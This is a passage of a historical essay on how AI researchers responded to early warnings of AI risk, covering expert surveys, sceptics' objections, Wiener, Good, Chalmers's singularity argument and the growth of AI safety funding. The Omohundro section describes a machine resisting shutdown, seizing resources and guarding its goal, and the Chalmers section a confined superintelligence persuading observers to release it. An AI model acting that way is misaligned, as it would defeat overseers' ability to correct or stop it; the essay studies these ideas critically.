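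Korb gave human-level AI an even chance by 2200 and thought no project was near success, yet he wrote that without a good ethical case the research might have to stop. Monica Anderson, who had founded a company to work on the problem, gave human-level AI an even chance by 2026 and put the chance of extinction at 0.00%. So how soon a researcher expected human-level AI did not determine how much they worried about it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) makes a similar distinction among objections to work on AI risk, classifying "too far" as an objection about priorities and "we can always just turn it off" as a technical one.

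### Doubts about timing

The best argument that human-level AI was far off came from experience of how hard the work was. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona told Kruel that sixty years of research had shown that generality was hard and specialisation easy. Littman described human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right and each adding little visible improvement once it worked. A researcher Kruel did not name thought the field had reached an impasse and needed a breakthrough from someone comparable to Newton or Einstein. Nobody can predict when such a discovery will come, so on this view a forecast of 20 years has no better basis than one of 200.

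Yampolskiy replies that making AI safe may take even longer than building it, and that the machines might arrive earlier than expected. The survey of the most-cited authors gives his second point some support, since the minority who answered put a 10% chance on the machines arriving by 2024. But a researcher in 2011 could have accepted both points and still not known what to work on.

Another reason for doing nothing was that advanced AI seemed too difficult or too distant. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina had thought about Kruel's questions for a long time and was surprised that more people weren't concerned, but he wasn't worried because the problems of AI seemed so difficult at the time. William Uther, an Australian researcher, thought making AI safe was a worthwhile goal for a small number of people but considered superintelligence too distant for the work to be urgent.

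Pei Wang, who was trying to build a general AI himself, made this objection by asking what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to prove an aeroplane safe before building one. A machine that learns would behave according to its experience as well as its design, so Wang thought that people would have to educate it to be friendly and could not prove in advance that it would be. J. Storrs Hall, another AGI researcher, wanted engineers to rely on ordinary testing and quality assurance.

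The comparison with aircraft works if people can survive the early mistakes. Engineers made flying safer partly by studying crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. The early risk groups feared a machine whose first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it. Wang rejected that premise because he saw no convincing case that a machine could quickly turn itself into something uncontrollable. His advice on timing, to build first and learn from experience, depends on this belief about the risk.

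Researchers also had the field's broken promises in mind. Hector Levesque, who worked on knowledge representation in Canada, thought awareness of AI risk was low because the technology was "well behind what was predicted in the past". Peter Gacs, a theoretical computer scientist, was wary of giving dates because the promise of AI was already 50 years old. Leo Pape, who worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, thought the public greatly overestimated AI's abilities, and therefore its risks, because of films and scientists who oversold their results.

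Littman had encountered that belief himself. Whenever he demonstrated a learning robot, someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He found that the question stopped all useful discussion of the research. He thought society was already aware of the risks but lacked enough technical understanding to judge them.

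The record of premature forecasts is a fair reason to expect human-level AI later than enthusiasts do. Müller and Bostrom themselves note that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked. But the record has no bearing on how such machines would behave. Loveland, the interviewee who put eventual extinction at 95%, thought that experts usually foresee the right developments but are terrible at predicting when they will happen, because they overlook the obstacles.

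In the formula S × T × D ÷ R, a long wait lowers D, because early work has more time to become irrelevant, and the lack of anything to study lowers T. Doubts about timing do not change the stakes, S. A researcher who had these doubts could accept every step of the early risk groups' argument and still think funding should wait.

### Nearer dangers

Many interviewees considered other dangers more pressing. Hayes was most concerned about global warming, Nilsson about terrorists with nuclear weapons, and Uther about engineered diseases. Cohen expected people to destroy their own research base and fight over the remaining water and land before anyone could build a dangerous machine. Others worried more about AI's present effects than its distant ones. Loveland feared that automation would leave more people permanently unemployed after each recession, and one anonymous expert feared that people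 who let AI solve their problems would lose the ability to think for themselves.

The strongest version of this argument is that attention is limited. Scientists could already measure a warming climate and count nuclear warheads, but the chain of events that would lead to a hostile superintelligence was conjectural. The AAAI panel had given similar reasons for turning to privacy and criminal software.

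The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Hayes thought that civilisation might not survive global warming, but he did not think that humans would go extinct. Extinction would be an even greater loss, so a smaller chance of it might still deserve some effort. Second, few AI researchers could do much about the climate or nuclear terrorism in their working hours. Any time they did not spend on long-term AI risk would mostly go to ordinary AI research. The comparison with misuse and unemployment is fairer, since those problems required much the same expertise.

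### Doubts about the risk itself

The more fundamental objection was that designers would stay in control because they had no reason to build a machine that wanted to take it from them. Hayes argued to Kruel that a superintelligent machine could be like an unworldly scholar who answers questions, thinks about what people ask and has no desire to change the world. It would have no lust for power unless somebody set out to give it one, and as far as he knew nobody was doing so. Uther similarly said that most of his colleagues were working on artificial intelligence, by which he meant tools that work out how to do a given task, and not on "artificial self-motivation".

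Hayes was disputing a central part of the early risk groups' argument. Omohundro's reasons for expecting a machine to protect itself and gather resources apply to machines that pursue goals in the world, and Hayes denied that useful machines had to do so. The translation programs and game players of 2011 supported his view, since none of them pursued any goal once the task was over.

Other interviewees doubted that people would limit themselves to such machines. Gacs thought it impossible to regulate AI like a dangerous microbe, because people were handing decisions over to smart machines day by day to gain an advantage, sometimes a competitive one. In a story he had made up almost forty years earlier, a world war breaks out, and the American and Soviet computers each advise their own side to drop its first bomb on its own headquarters. The Americans ignore the advice, while the more disciplined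 Soviets follow it and win because it was right, and from then on the machines rule. Schmidhuber expected that once somebody published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give it their own goals, some of which would conflict with humanity's.

Some researchers thought an off switch would be enough. Uther thought one would be easy to build in, and that if anyone started a machine that would try to destroy humanity, everyone else would quickly destroy it. Anderson pictured ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of the previous year's best AI, who could always unplug the latest model. Her argument is stronger because the defenders have machines too. It fails only if the newest machine is far more capable than the one before, which is why the speed of an intelligence explosion mattered so much.

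Littman doubted that such a leap would happen because he thought intelligence improves through experiments in the world, which take time, and that no amount of introspection could greatly speed this up. He gave a human-level machine essentially no chance of becoming vastly superhuman within days and a 1% chance within five years. Uther pointed out that a laboratory of 50 researchers is arguably more intelligent than any one person and can work on making better laboratories, yet this has not led to runaway growth.

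The experts flatly disagreed about whether a human-level machine would quickly become vastly superhuman. Nilsson thought there was a 50% chance of this happening within days and a 90% chance within five years. Cohen, who put the risk of extinction near zero, was sure that a machine able to read and understand would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. He was calm mainly because he thought such a machine was "well beyond our grasp". That reason would no longer have held if one had come within reach, though Littman's reason for calm still would have.

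### Disbelief and low priority

Saying that the field dismissed long-term AI risk can mean that researchers judged the risk unreal or that they gave it little thought and no time. Some plainly disbelieved it, including Hayes and Dreyfus. Peter Bentley of University College London told Kruel that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world. Many others gave probabilities of 1% or less.

But a low probability doesn't by itself make a problem unimportant. Nilsson's 0.01% chance of extinction this century, in a world of seven billion people, means 700,000 expected deaths. He thought that awareness of the risk was too low and that work on it should begin at once, with a little more money at first and vastly more as general AI came closer. Franklin called the probability tiny, but said the harm would be so great that he found the expected loss hard to estimate. Neither man dismissed the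 subject, although a poll that recorded only their probabilities would put them close to Hayes.

There is stronger evidence that researchers gave long-term risk little attention than that they considered and rejected it. Schmidhuber told Kruel that some researchers were interested in the risks but that "most don't think it's relevant right now". Franklin said most seemed to give little or no thought to AGI, and he asked Kruel to warn readers that his own replies were "strictly half-baked". One expert, who strongly supported asking well-informed people for probabilities, declined to give any because "I am sure I should know more about this, but I don't", though the same expert offered to say more in a bar.

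Some of the researchers who answered had a different argument in mind. Gacs, who had not read Ray Kurzweil's books, assumed that Kruel's questions came from them. In his emails, Kruel asked questions without making the case for worrying, so researchers who rejected the idea had often rejected a film plot or a forecast of the singularity. Nilsson was an exception, since he directed Kruel to an article by Omohundro. Years later, the researcher Ben Garfinkel still thought that very few sceptical experts had fully engaged with the argument, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

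Experts can't study every warning that outsiders send them, and they are often right to rely on a quick judgement. Closer study might not have persuaded them either. One anonymous expert who already knew the Singularity Institute considered its people well-meaning, thoughtful and highly intelligent, but still thought that none of them had a realistic picture of how thinking works.

Yampolskiy compares doubt about AI risk with climate change denial and defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. He quotes the AAAI panel's conclusions in discussing such denial. The label does not fit the years before 2014, because there was no consensus to deny and the early risk groups had no measurements like those of climate science to show researchers.

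Different kinds of doubt could be removed by different things. Faster progress in AI might weaken a doubt about timing without anyone hearing a better argument, but it did not change everyone's mind. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman still expected machines as smart as humans only in the far future and saw no value in work on long-term risk. Progress gave researchers who doubted the danger itself even less reason to reconsider. Alan Bundy of Edinburgh had told Kruel that he wanted to question the assumptions behind questions like Kruel's. By 2016, Bundy held that any threat from AI came from something other than excessive intelligence, as the title of his *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016) suggests.

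## Academics who took the risk seriously

The fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines is about as old as AI research. The academics who expressed it before 2014, some of them eminent, came from several disciplines, and few pursued the subject for long. The replies they received, and the lack of replies, help show whether the field rejected the argument or ignored it.

### Wiener and Good

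In May 1960 *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener warned that machines that learn might develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". He was worried about a machine with the wrong goal, not one that rebels. If a country trained a machine on war games and scored it by rules that didn't quite match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything else, including national survival. He compared the machine's owners to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it.

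One of Wiener's examples was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat Samuel. That September, Samuel published a refutation in the same journal, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". That answers the fear that a machine will rebel, but Wiener's war machine follows its owners' instructions exactly, and the instructions are wrong.

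I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, presented his ideas to AI researchers early. According to the blog post *Good 1964*, his famous paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965) grew out of two talks, one of them in the AI sessions of an engineering society's meeting in January 1963.

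Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

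The first step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is fairly secure. If people designed the original machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But Good did not show how large each later improvement would be, and if the improvements shrink quickly, the total gain may be small.

Good was not asking anyone to slow down either. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The section on the value of such machines takes up about four of more than 50 pages, and most of the rest concerns memory, meaning and how groups of brain cells might represent them. Good later became more pessimistic. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

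### Warnings in the AI literature

Over the following decades, warnings occasionally appeared in books and magazines that AI researchers read. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists two. In Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described how hard it would be to control machines smarter than people and to match their goals to ours. In 1987, the science writer Mitchell Waldrop argued in AAAI's *AI Magazine* that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it, and he called for a theory and practice of "machine ethics".

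Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington studied part of the problem. They worked on "softbots", programs that carry out a user's requests on a computer by planning a series of commands. A softbot told to free disk space could do so by deleting files its user needs. In "The First Law of Robotics", presented at AAAI's 1994 conference, they asked how to define harm precisely enough for a planning program to avoid it. They added two kinds of instruction, one listing conditions the softbot must not change and the other listing conditions it could change but must restore before it finished.

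This is a small version of Wiener's problem, along with an algorithm for addressing it. The algorithm depends on someone listing the things that matter and on the softbot correctly predicting what its commands will do, which is far easier for files on a disk than for the wider world. Researchers could work on safe softbots without worrying about superhuman machines. Etzioni later sat on the AAAI panel, and Yampolskiy, who calls him an early leader in AI safety, counts him among the sceptics about AI risk.

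Two works from 2008 dealt with much more capable machines. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π (a program that acts) gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. The definition still illustrates one of the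 early risk groups' points, because an agent can score highly without caring about anything people value. Legg ended the thesis by discussing the dangers, and thought a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power.

Stephen Omohundro, who had taught computer science at the University of Illinois, presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first AGI conference. The paper begins with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Omohundro claimed that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

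Suppose a chess-playing robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if somebody switches it off. Being switched off would lose it those wins, so it has a reason to take any easy way of preventing that. It also has a reason to gather resources, because more computing power would help it find better moves. And it has a reason to protect its goal, because it would win no more chess games if a programmer replaced that goal with checkers. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, such as proving theorems or curing patients. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because he expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

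The argument applies only to a machine that plans for the long term, understands that people can switch it off, and can act to prevent it. No chess program of 2008 met those conditions. A machine whose task is soon over also has much less to gain from staying on.

His paper soon reached the field's standard textbook. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, came out at the end of 2009. It lists among the risks of AI the possibility that success "might mean the end of the human race". Russell and Norvig discuss Good's intelligence explosion and cite both Omohundro and Yudkowsky. They add their own example, in which a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering decides to end the human race, since people would find a way to suffer even in paradise. The discussion takes up only a few pages near the end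 of a book of more than 1,000 pages, and many students probably never reached it. Still, from 2010 AI researchers could hardly claim that nobody had presented the argument to them.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

The fullest academic exchange before 2014 began with a philosopher. David Chalmers, whose main subject is consciousness, had been a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. An invitation to speak at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2009 led him to write *The Singularity* (2010), which appeared in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. He remarked that academics had largely ignored the subject, perhaps because it seemed so speculative, and wanted to state the argument so that critics would have to say which step they rejected:

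1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person, which he called AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step in Chalmers's argument holds only if no "defeaters" prevent it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. He set loose time limits because he distrusted predictions based on faster hardware. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

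For the first step, he argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. The second step depends on what he called extendible methods. Human reproduction creates intelligence, but nobody can easily improve it to produce geniuses, whereas programs and learning algorithms nearly always have room for improvement.

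The third step depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considered a case in which the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of their type, but doubted they would occur, because small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design.

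Some philosophers doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow in this way. Ned Block suggested that it might be a disparate "bag of tricks", as the blog post *The Singularity, Again* recounts. Chalmers had a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It needs some ability, perhaps programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability and is linked to other abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. He considered it an open question whether those links exist.

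Chalmers also discussed the danger itself, which the AAAI panel's interim report had left largely unexamined. He wrote that if a very powerful machine valued scientific progress and was merely indifferent to people, nobody could expect humanity to survive in the long run. He leaned towards David Hume's view that reason does not dictate values, but allowed that Immanuel Kant might be right and that more rational machines might also be more moral.

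He suggested testing early systems inside a simulated world, but thought this would fail against a superintelligence. Any system worth observing can affect its observers, he argued, so it could persuade them to let it out. Competition could also make caution harder. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block such machines, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then build one first.

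### The 2012 symposium

In 2010, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed that the paper would suit a special issue. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), the journal invited replies from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others, and received enough for two issues. Chalmers responded to the 26 articles in another paper called *The Singularity* (2012). He counted eight AI researchers among the contributors and sorted nearly all the articles by their attitude.

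| Attitude to an intelligence explosion | Articles | AI researchers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse it as likely | about 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber |
| Sympathetic | about 11 | Goertzel, Shanahan, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | none |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | about 7 | Aleksander, McDermott |

Six of the eight AI researchers were favourable, but they do not represent the field. Ben Goertzel, Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber all worked on general AI themselves. Believing in an explosion also did not mean fearing one. Only three of the 26 articles were mainly about how to make the outcome good.

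Drew McDermott of Yale University, one of the two AI researchers who rejected the argument outright, pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. He also denied that any method of improving machines can continue indefinitely. Part of his case rested on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If it is true, there are many problems for which no program, however much it is improved, can quickly find a solution in every case, even though checking a proposed solution is quick.

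Chalmers answered that his argument did not need a method without limits, because a small extension would produce the first AI+, which could then invent better methods. His reply to the point about shrinking improvements was that his definitions already required each generation to gain at least a fixed amount. McDermott could still doubt that such generations would keep coming, as Chalmers partly conceded. Chalmers added that speed alone might be enough. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did on the Manhattan Project in five years would be far beyond people, even if its reasoning were no deeper than theirs.

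Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute also replied to the argument from P ≠ NP. They said that a machine would only have to greatly outperform people, not solve every hard problem quickly, and Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed. McDermott's other doubts didn't depend on P ≠ NP. According to Awret, McDermott also held that hardware breakthroughs come unpredictably, so nobody could count on steady improvement.

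The other sceptic, Igor Aleksander, argued that AI was nowhere near human level and that designing a greater intelligence would require people to understand their own minds completely. Chalmers thought the first point was a reason to doubt that human-level AI would arrive within years or perhaps decades, but not within centuries. He replied to the second that people might reach human-level AI by simulating a brain in physical detail, without much theoretical understanding of it, and that artificial evolution or machine learning might take a quite different route from human intelligence.

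Marcus Hutter agreed with nearly everything in the original paper and asked what an intelligence explosion would look like. His *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes two forms. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. A society of minds running on it would soon move too fast for people to follow, and people might not even recognise it as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The minds inside might not notice the change either if everything around them sped up equally. In an outward explosion, computers take over more and more matter. People would have to compete with them for resources. Their only option would probably be to flee, and they would soon lose that option too.

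Hutter was a well-regarded theorist of AI who described human extinction as a plausible result of his field's success. He thought a singularity was most likely to be prevented by people losing interest in building the machines that would cause it, though he did not think this very likely. He also believed that market forces would make it very difficult to stop the research. His article contains no programme for making the machines safe.

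Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would stop anyone from creating a more powerful one until humanity understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence, so it would be out of date by the time it was ready. Roman Yampolskiy proposed ways to confine a dangerous AI, and traced the problem to a 1973 paper on computer security by Butler Lampson.

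McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that other subjects mattered more. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. This modest demand answers the objection about nearer dangers better than a claim that AI should come first. Chalmers admitted that the hundred might not improve the outcome, but said that nobody could judge this without a good deal of thinking.

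By Chalmers's count, only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail, and McDermott was the only AI researcher among them. Chalmers was also disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought the whole case might depend on. His complaint is slightly unfair, because McDermott's shrinking series and Aleksander's suggestion, as Awret summarises it, that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design both bear directly on that thesis.

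A teacher in a Berkeley audience offered perhaps the sharpest test of the thesis. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so by Good's reasoning a "superteacher" could train even better teachers and set off a teaching explosion, yet none has happened. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the brain may impose limits that would not apply to machines. The example shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough, and that its defenders need evidence about how machine design in particular improves.

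Some philosophers were less patient. In a piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Massimo Pigliucci called a lecture by Chalmers on the subject the sort of thing that gives philosophy a bad name.

### Institutes and conferences

Until 2005 an academic interested in these questions had few colleagues to discuss them with. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, but no permanent group came out of them. FHI gave the subject a base in a leading university, and its work began to reach other academics. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical report on simulating a human brain, which Chalmers used to support his first step. The same year Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* for Oxford University Press, which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky.

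The AGI conferences brought people who wanted to build general AI together with people who feared it. Omohundro spoke at the first one, and in December 2012 FHI hosted the conference in Oxford alongside a meeting on the effects and safety of general AI. But most mainstream researchers stayed away, and having so many enthusiasts there probably did little to reassure them.

Cambridge followed in 2012, when the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2013. None of the three founders was an AI researcher. In *Our Final Century* (2003), as Burden and colleagues recall, Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. The centre also studied dangers from biotechnology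 and climate change, so he could help found it without adopting Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts.

### How far the field replied

Where these arguments appeared explains why most AI researchers paid so little attention better than the standing of the people who made them. Wiener, Good, Chalmers and Rees were all distinguished, and Russell and Norvig had written the textbook from which much of the field learned AI. Weld and Etzioni published at a leading AI conference, but their paper was about software that manages files. Good published in a volume of surveys, Legg in his thesis, Omohundro at a new conference on the margins of the field, and Chalmers in a journal about consciousness. A researcher could keep up with the main AI journals and conferences and miss all four. Only Weld and Etzioni offered an algorithm that other people could run and improve.

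The writers who worried about superintelligence also shared a way of framing the danger. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complains that they treated it as a technical matter of giving machines the right goals and did not question the economic system that would produce the machines. Chalmers's conversation at West Point and Hutter's remark about market forces are exceptions. The technical framing should have appealed to engineers, but they could do little with it before 2014.

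Chalmers's footnotes suggest that the literature was small. He named only four authors as exceptions to academic neglect of the singularity: Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The list is incomplete, since he cited Legg and Omohundro elsewhere in the same paper, but a thorough writer with good contacts would not have missed a large debate.

Organised replies from AI researchers came late. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws its case against an intelligence explosion mainly from *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), an article by the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh. Walsh argued that the human level of intelligence is not special, that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns, and that some problems are too complex for any machine to solve quickly. McDermott had made the last two points in 2012. The objections were therefore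 available before 2014, but few researchers had thought them worth setting out.

That does not make the early arguments sound. Scientists routinely ignore claims they cannot test, and some who did respond, such as Samuel and McDermott, had real objections. But most published criticism concerned whether an intelligence explosion would occur. Omohundro's account of why a capable machine might resist its operators received much less criticism, although the fear of losing control depends on it. The debate Chalmers had hoped for over the proportionality thesis continues. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, published a long critique of the singularity hypothesis in 2024, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still cites equations for runaway growth that Moravec wrote in 1999 and 2003.

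## The view that neglect made the field cheap to influence

People who see the neglect as an opportunity point first to how little money was involved. When hardly anyone works on a problem, one donor can fund a large share of the work, and each early recruit may bring in others.

### What the field spent

Funders usually call work on long-term AI risk "AI safety", though some use the term more broadly. Sebastian Farquhar estimated in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) that total spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, about $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. Nearly all the 2014 money went to two of the early risk groups, MIRI (roughly $0.95 million) and FHI (roughly $0.8 million). By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject.

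Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He tried to count money when people did the work, not when a donor announced a grant. He left out mainstream computer science that might prove relevant, including research on verification, which the AAAI panel had considered valuable. If even $20 million of such research a year was useful, the true total for 2014 was about 12 times his figure.

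His numbers for companies are rough, because they rest on conversations and a guess that each researcher cost $300,000 a year. He also warned that a researcher who moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his figures but not necessarily achieve ten times as much. So although spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, the amount of work probably grew more slowly.

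Spending was probably even lower before 2014. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders from 2000 to 2012, and dates MIRI's considerable growth to later years.

The sums are now much larger. The estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field. In August 2026 alone, the grantmaker committed slightly more than it had in all of 2025.

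These totals aren't strictly comparable with Farquhar's. They count some multi-year grants in full, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. Manifund counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, and the $250 million it expects from the OpenAI Foundation covers biological and computer security as well as the safety of AI models. But the totals leave out most government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The estimate for 2026 could easily be wrong by half, but spending would still have grown several hundredfold since 2014.

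### What another dollar could do

People usually turn these totals into a claim about influence by assuming that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, argued that this is often a reasonable expectation when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of costing $1 million to $10 million to solve, a 10% chance of costing $10 million to $100 million, and a 10% chance of costing $100 million to $1 billion. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success for $9 million, while the same gain costs $900 million when spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion.

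If the benefit is k × log R, where R is total spending and k is a constant, one more dollar adds k ÷ R, so its value is inversely proportional to what others are spending. The table compares a dollar spent in 2014 with a dollar spent later, and with a 2014 dollar that a donor invested at 5% a year and spent later.

| Later year | Spending in that year | Value of a dollar in 2014 relative to a dollar that year | What $1 invested in 2014 had become | Value of spending in 2014 relative to investing until that year |
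|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 3.7 | $1.10 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | $566 million | 323 | $1.71 | 189 |
| 2026 | $1,852 million | 1,058 | $1.80 | 589 |

An extra $100,000 would have raised the field's spending by almost 6% in 2014, but the same amount raises spending by only about 0.005% in 2026. A donor who waited two years would have lost more than two thirds of the effect. One who waited until 2026 would have needed a return of about 79% a year to match the effect of giving in 2014, which is more than any ordinary investment could have earned.

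Under logarithmic returns, a dollar's effect depends only on its share of total spending, so higher salaries reduce the advantage of having volunteered early but not of having donated early. If an hour of work costs ten times as much in 2026 as it did in 2014, a 1,000-fold increase in spending buys only about 100 times as many hours. An early volunteer's advantage was therefore about a tenth of an early donor's.

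The calculation assumes that the problem was as tractable in 2014 as it is in 2026. If it was only a 589th as tractable, the donor who invested did equally well. Tractability has very likely risen, since researchers can now run experiments on capable systems that did not exist in 2014. Coefficient Giving, which alone is spending several hundred times the field's 2014 budget, reports that there are still more promising projects than people to work on them. Since the field's funding has grown a thousandfold, this suggests that the supply of useful work has grown too.

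The models in Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) show a more serious weakness in the calculation. In them, R is everything people will spend on the problem before they need a solution, not one year's budget. Suppose the total will be $10 billion. A dollar from 2014 and a dollar from 2026 each add one dollar to that total, so they do equal good, and the donor who invested and now has $1.80 does better. The neglect of 2014 confers no advantage, because later donors would have paid for the same work.

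The yearly comparison is right only if 2014 offered something that later money could not buy. An early effort might affect how people first understood the problem, or make the field grow faster. In another model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts further work. Increasing the total work done so far by 1% then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the early risk groups had spent $10 million in all by the end of 2014, and that the total later reached $3 billion. Another $100,000 in 2014 would have added 1% to the early total, and that 1% would later be worth $30 million of extra work. If the $100,000 had been invested until 2026 instead, it would have grown to only about $180,000.

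Cotton-Barratt thought the assumptions behind this model were probably unrealistic too, and that the truth lay between his two models. The growth model assumes that earlier work is the main cause of the field's growth. If advances in AI would have brought in researchers and donors anyway, most of the extra $30 million disappears. The case for cheap influence depends much more on whether early work caused later work than on how little was spent in 2014.

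### Ord on the timing of early work

In July 2014, when the field was still tiny, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* which kinds of work people should do early and which later. He began with a reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help.

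Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the greatest risk, or that she had worked on the wrong part of it. Mainstream researchers might have done the same work without her, or regulation might have mattered more. He wrote that nobody could blame her for not knowing the future, but she had left herself needlessly exposed to bad luck. She could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

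Ord gave four reasons for starting early. The first three concern what he called course setting, self-improvement and growth:

- If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, finding this out early saves more wasted effort than finding it out late.
- Skills, good management and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- An hour spent recruiting early on could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work later, at least until the most easily interested people have joined.

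Faster growth was not always better, in his view, since it could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

His remaining reason was serial depth, meaning that some work has to happen in order, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. A large late budget therefore can't fully make up for lost time. Ord was least certain about this reason because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. Coefficient Giving argued similarly in 2026 that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Like Ord's examples, that argument supports starting a few years ahead rather than decades ahead.

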